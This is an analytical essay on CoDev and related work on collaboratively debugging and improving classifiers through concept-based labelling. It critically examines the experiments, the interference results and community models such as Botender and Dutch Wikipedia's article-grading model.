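Teaching a concept takes more work than correcting one bad prediction. In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) make a general argument for this kind of extra work, using the example of a self-driving system involved in a fatal crash with a parked fire truck in 2023. They found no reports of further fire truck crashes, so they infer that the developer probably fixed that specific situation. In 2025, however, the same system failed near a stopped school bus, probably in a staged test, since the headline of the article they cite mentions "kid-sized dummies". They argue that both failures involved a public service vehicle stopped in traffic with pedestrians nearby, and that a repair aimed at that condition might have prevented the second.

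They support this with a simple mathematical model. In each round, one of $M$ situations comes up at random, and if the system still fails in it, the developer attempts a repair that succeeds with probability $p$. Fixing all $M$ failures one by one takes on average

$$\frac{M}{p}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{M}\right)$$

rounds. For 1,000 failures and a 90% success rate, this is about 8,300 rounds. The last failure alone takes about 1,100, because it has only a one in a thousand chance of coming up each time.

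Suppose the failures fall into 50 equal groups, each with a common cause, and a successful repair fixes a whole group. The same formula applies, with 50 in place of 1,000. Even if the success rate drops to 45%, the work takes about 500 rounds. The success rate would have to fall to just under 3% before group repairs took as many rounds as repairing failures one at a time.

The gain disappears when failures share no cause. With 1,000 groups of one failure each and a 45% success rate, the formula gives about 16,600 rounds, twice as many as for single repairs.

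Chang and colleagues do not mention CoDev, so applying their argument to it is an inference. They do describe behavioural testing, the approach behind CheckList and AdaTest, as "closer to a proactive framing". A CoDev concept resembles one of their groups because labelling one part of it can correct the model's predictions on many related sentences. But a concept usually takes several rounds of labelling, and the user must first recognise that the failures belong together.

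Their model also leaves out interference, because it assumes that no repair undoes an earlier one. They argue that this favours both strategies equally, but it may not. Fewer rounds of retraining mean fewer chances to break something, but a broader repair changes more predictions and could do more damage each time.

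## How strong is the evidence that many people can improve one model together?

Khani and Ribeiro end their paper by hoping that people will one day develop language models the way they develop open source software or Wikipedia. They speculate that a large and varied group of contributors would make models better and fairer. They write that this will require equivalents of regression tests and of diffs, which show programmers the lines a proposed change alters. They call CoDev a step in this direction.

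The workshop slides by Khani and Ribeiro repeat the hope almost word for word, but Ribeiro's other talks and posts from that year focus on finding and fixing bugs. In the abstract of *Adaptive Testing and Debugging*, a talk at Stanford, Ribeiro (2023) mentions avoiding "conflicts and interference between debugging attempts" but doesn't mention open source or Wikipedia. *Testing Language Models (and Prompts) Like We Test Software*, a post he wrote with Lundberg in Towards Data Science, is about a developer testing an email assistant.

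Other researchers have the same goal. *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software* proposes a community-based system with small updates that are easy to share, and ways to merge models and test proposed changes. *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023) extends Git, the most widely used tool for tracking changes to code, to track changes to models. But a contributor can't tell from a list of altered weights how the model's behavior will change. CoDev comes closer to a readable record of the change by finding inputs on which the old and new versions give different outputs.

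### The CoDev experiments

The first experiment built on an earlier repair of the duplicate-question classifier. Ribeiro and Lundberg had used AdaTest, which searches for failures with GPT-3's help, on six concepts until new failures became hard to find. Khani and Ribeiro started CoDev with the resulting examples and soon found about five more kinds of bug in each concept.

Some of these bugs were shortcuts: the classifier had learned that becoming "a positive person" means the same as becoming "a person who is not negative", but it now also treated "a mysterious person" and "someone with no mystery" as duplicates. In other cases it had learned too little, and failed to match "a blind person" with "someone who has lost his (physical) vision". AdaTest had clearly left bugs behind, but the experiment is weaker evidence that CoDev is the better tool, because CoDev built on AdaTest's examples,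 and Khani and Ribeiro don't report what AdaTest would have found with the same extra effort.

They then measured interference between concepts. For each tool, they finetuned one model on the examples for an original concept and another on those examples plus the ones for a second concept. They generated new inputs for the original concept and labelled 50 on which the two models disagreed. They did this for two pairs of concepts. The concepts in one pair were similar, while in the other the second concept (a modifier changes the question) conflicted with the original (X is the negation of its opposite).

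| Second concept | Tool | Broken | Fixed | Remaining cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | CoDev | 7 | 5 | 38 |
| Conflicting | AdaTest | 24 | 2 | 24 |
| Similar | CoDev | 9 | 20 | 21 |
| Similar | AdaTest | 18 | 18 | 14 |

CoDev did less damage in both pairs, but the evidence is weaker than "7 of 50" suggests. The classifier has only two labels, so when two models disagree, one of them must be right, and every clear case is either broken or fixed. The remaining cases must be those that Khani and Ribeiro set aside as invalid, outside the concept or unclear. That leaves only 12 usable cases for CoDev in the conflicting pair, of which the new concept broke 7, compared with 24 of 26 for AdaTest. The counts also don't show how often the two models disagreed, so we can't work out what share of the whole concept was damaged. Khani and Ribeiro write in the introduction that CoDev fixes bugs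 "without interference", but some interference remained.

Khani and Ribeiro next tested whether CoDev could recover from misleading examples. The concept consisted of Amazon reviews containing "battery life" or "my skin". In the ten starting examples, every battery review was positive and every skin review was negative. CoDev added ten more examples in each of five rounds. For comparison, they finetuned the same classifier on an equal number of random reviews that all followed the false pattern.

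| Training | Accuracy on reviews that follow the false pattern | Accuracy on the whole concept |
|---|---|---|
| None on this concept | 86.7% | 82.6% |
| Plain data collection | 98.6% | 80.7% |
| CoDev | 94.9% | 94.5% |

The classifier learned the false pattern with plain data collection but mostly avoided it with CoDev. According to Khani and Ribeiro, GPT-3 began to write reviews that broke the pattern because the local and global models disagreed on those reviews.

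A larger model, trained on Amazon reviews and 98.6% accurate, supplied the labels in this test, so no person took part. The comparison was also unfair because the randomly collected reviews could not include any counterexamples. A fairer test would have had GPT-3 write varied reviews without a local model to steer it. Without that test, the gain could come from the search for disagreements or simply from GPT-3's ability to write positive reviews of skin cream.

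The last experiment does test the search method on its own, because each method picked examples from a fixed pool of text and GPT-3 wrote none of them. The experiment compared it with random selection and uncertainty sampling, a standard technique that picks the examples a model is least sure about. One task was natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model started with 93.5% accuracy on ordinary test data but only 23.5% on a concept called downward monotonicity, which covers inferences from the general to the specific, such as from "All cats like tuna" to "All small cats like tuna". It learned this concept together with the reverse concept, which covers inferences from the specific to the general. In the other task, a sentiment classifier trained on e-book reviews learned four more product categories at the same time.

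Over ten rounds of 50 labels, CoDev averaged 91.9% on the inference concepts, against 91.6% for uncertainty sampling and 89.6% for random choice. On the product categories, the figures were 88.2%, 87.9% and 87.6%. On the worst concept in each task, CoDev led uncertainty sampling by only 0.1 points. These are averages of ten runs, reported without their spread, so a lead of 0.1 to 0.3 points may be noise. This is a weak result for a framework built around the disagreements of local models, since uncertainty sampling needs no local models. A local model can also be used to recheck a concept later, but this experiment did not test that.

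### Four people, each working alone

Khani and Ribeiro's paper describes participants only in a pilot, which the NeurIPS version calls "very small". One computer scientist and three people who knew nothing about AI each chose a concept in sentiment or toxicity and used CoDev for five to seven rounds. The first version of the paper put its comparison with AdaTest under the heading "CoDev with real users", but that passage describes no participants, and the NeurIPS version changed the heading.

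One of the four users worked on sentiment and Islam. The classifier already agreed with the user's labels for all of their starting sentences, so it seemed to have no bug. The first round then suggested "Alice practices Islam daily", which the global model labelled negative, and "Alice is a radical Islamist", which the local model labelled neutral. The user judged both labels wrong. Later rounds suggested harder cases, such as a sentence about something the president of ISIS had said. Eventually the user could no longer decide on the right label, and the same happened to the other three.

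Khani and Ribeiro take this as a sign that the users had taught the model the clear part of their concepts. That is plausible and fits Ribeiro and Lundberg's experience, described in their Towards Data Science post, that developers usually start with "a vague sense of what they want to build" and work out the details as new cases come up. But the participants judged the improvement themselves, and the paper gives no accuracy figures for their models. The participants also worked separately. CoDev is meant for several people changing one model together, but none of the paper's experiments had people do this.

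### Twelve people and one pooled model

The closest test is a companion study. He, Ribeiro and Khani (2023), in *Targeted Data Generation*, had a program look for groups of errors instead of relying on users to notice them. The program sorts validation data into groups that the classifier represents in similar ways internally, then estimates whether more examples would help. To do this, it trains a second model $M'$ on the original training data plus part of a group $c$, and compares it with the original model $M$:

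$$\text{GC}(c) = \text{Acc}(M', c_{\text{val}}) - \text{Acc}(M, c_{\text{val}})$$

$$\text{IC}(c) = \text{Acc}(M, D_{\text{val}}) - \text{Acc}(M', D_{\text{val}})$$

GC is the gain in accuracy on other examples from the same group, and IC is the loss on the validation data as a whole. A group is worth extending if GC is high and IC is close to zero.

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 12 people who had experience with language models like GPT-3 and gave each one a group of examples with many model errors. Two groups came from the film-review sentences of SST, and ten from MNLI, a standard dataset for natural language inference. The participants had 90 minutes to label new examples from GPT-3, using a local and a global model as in CoDev. The researchers then finetuned a separate model on each person's examples, and another on everyone's examples for the same task.

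Pooling worked fairly well on average, raising accuracy on the SST groups from 81.45% to 83.00% and on the MNLI groups from 60.57% to 64.85%. The MNLI groups averaged 65.03% when each had its own model, so one shared model kept nearly all the benefit. Two automatic methods made the MNLI average worse than it was without any repair. Giving difficult groups more weight in training lowered it to 58.57%, and adding machine-written paraphrases lowered it to 53.32%.

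The results for the individual MNLI groups are more mixed:

| Group | Original model | That person's examples only | Everyone's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.85% | 51.85% | 59.26% |
| 2 | 53.57% | 53.57% | 53.57% |
| 3 | 53.85% | 61.54% | 64.28% |
| 4 | 54.84% | 67.74% | 61.29% |
| 5 | 55.56% | 66.67% | 55.56% |
| 6 | 58.82% | 64.71% | 64.71% |
| 7 | 65.71% | 65.71% | 74.28% |
| 8 | 66.56% | 75.68% | 68.18% |
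| 9 | 68.75% | 66.67% | 68.75% |
| 10 | 76.19% | 76.19% | 78.57% |

Ribeiro and colleagues write that every group did better with the pooled examples than with the original model, but their own figures show no change for groups 2, 5 and 9. Group 5 had gained 11 points from its own examples and lost that whole gain when the other groups' examples were added. But groups 1, 7 and 10 improved only after pooling, so contributors can also help each other by accident. They suggest that one example may belong to several groups.

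Individual rows should be read with some caution. The scores for group 5 equal five ninths and six ninths, so its gain and loss could each reflect a single test example if the group had only nine. The gains on the full test sets were also modest, at 0.55 points for SST and 0.16 for MNLI, where the gain amounts to about eight of 4,908 sentence pairs.

Ribeiro and his colleagues also conclude that the groups improved "without interference", but they report high interference among the MNLI groups in a footnote. They dealt with it by mixing in two original training examples for every one from the participants, rather than by rechecking earlier concepts, which is CoDev's own remedy. No participant saw the others' work or had to repair a conflict with it. The result therefore supports pooling people's work at the end of a project more than it supports the continual editing of a shared model.

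Ribeiro and colleagues also left out a third dataset, the Quora question pairs, because every way of grouping them produced very high interference. They attribute this to inconsistent labels. For example, the dataset counts "Why is Deadpool so overrated" and "Is Deadpool overrated" as duplicates, but not "What makes life worth living?" and "Is life worth it?". Trial runs with new examples brought no clear benefit. CoDev's comparison with AdaTest used a classifier trained on this dataset, but with concepts from CheckList, where the labelling rule is much clearer. A community project would have to deal with both clearly and inconsistently labelled data.

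A collaborative project might also have to turn down some well-meant work, because volunteers who add examples on whatever interests them could make a model worse even if they label everything correctly. When He and colleagues extended randomly chosen SST sentences instead of the difficult groups, accuracy on those groups fell from 81.45% to 78.91%, and accuracy on the full test set fell from 93.77% to 93.17%.

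### Malicious users and real disagreements

Khani and Ribeiro admit that CoDev has no safeguard against a malicious user teaching the model harmful behaviour. Rechecking earlier concepts only catches conflicts with what other users have already taught, so a harmful concept on a new subject could pass. CoDev would then protect it from later changes like any other concept.

Wikipedia uses a bot called ClueBot NG to revert damaging edits, as Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2025) note in *Botender*. They also cite evidence that bots built by Wikipedia's patrollers to undo vandalism discouraged new contributors. CoDev stores each concept's examples separately, which should make it possible to delete a bad concept and finetune the model again without it. Somebody would still have to notice the problem and have the authority to delete the concept.

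CoDev also can't settle a literal disagreement, where two users want different labels for the same sentence, because no number of extra examples can determine which label to use. Khani and Ribeiro reply that CoDev can at least reveal such disagreements, so that users can discuss them, vote, or adjust the model to reflect several views. The NeurIPS version added the suggestion of discussion or voting.

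The paper leaves unclear which user supplies the labels during a recheck, and this affects whether a disagreement comes to light. If the earlier user does, the two sets of labels will conflict and both people can see it, but if the newcomer does, the new label goes into the training data and the earlier user may never hear of it. Such conflicts seem likely, since all four participants in the pilot reached sentences they could not label confidently even by their own standards.

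The evidence is also limited because Khani and Ribeiro tested CoDev mainly on classification, not on models that write text. They suggest an extension to those models but did not try it. A local model could be used to check whether a piece of writing suits its concept, and developers could train the main model to produce writing that passes all of these checks.

### How communities have handled disagreement

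Two more recent projects treat disagreement as a normal part of collaboration. In Botender, members of an online community write and edit the instructions for a shared chatbot. Kuo and colleagues designed it partly because people often edit such instructions with one situation in mind and accidentally change the bot's behaviour in others, which is much the same problem as interference.

When a member proposes a change, Botender generates example conversations that show what the bot would do. It looks for examples that people might disagree about, unlike CoDev, which picks examples on which two models disagree. Members vote on the examples to see where their expectations differ, then discuss and revise the instructions. The change takes effect once they reach some level of consensus. In an online experiment, participants found these examples better than standard test cases at revealing possible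 improvements and differences of opinion. Six communities on the chat platform Discord then used the system for five days and adapted their bots to local needs.

This is direct evidence that groups can shape one bot together, but the groups worked for only a short time and edited instructions, which anyone can read and reverse. CoDev instead changes the model's weights, so contributors have to test the model to see what an edit has done.

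Dutch Wikipedia provides a longer test that suits what Khani and Ribeiro hope for. Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream* how the site's editors and a team of developers built a model that grades articles from A to E. The editors had names for the best and worst articles but had failed since 2004 to agree on the grades in between, and they did not want to adopt English Wikipedia's scale.

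The developers started with a deliberately crude model that defined a C article mainly by its length, and invited editors to criticise 100 of its predictions. The editors used what they learned to write better guidelines. Three of them then graded each of another 100 articles and disagreed on 56.

CoDev could not have proceeded from there, because it needs one right label for each article. The developers asked the editors why they had disagreed. One reason was a rule that any article graded above E must have at least one source. Some editors applied it so strictly that they gave low grades to good articles with old-fashioned references. After a discussion, the editors moved the requirement up to grade C and relaxed the definition of a source. They settled the disputed labels under the new rule, and the developers retrained the model on 160 articles. It reached 80.8% accuracy across the five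 grades, and the group agreed to use it on a trial basis.

Editors could also report odd predictions at any time on a page whose name roughly means "strange ducks in the pond". An experienced editor reviewed the reports each week and discussed them with the community. Sometimes the model was wrong and needed a new label. In other cases the guideline was wrong, or the model was right and the editor had misunderstood it.

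Halfaker and colleagues had no comparison group, and one of them was the editor who led the discussions, so their account isn't independent. The main phase took a year and a half for one model with one narrow task. Even so, the project got a real community past a question it had argued over for more than 15 years. It did so by letting people change the concept's definition as well as the model, whereas in CoDev each concept belongs to the user who brought it.
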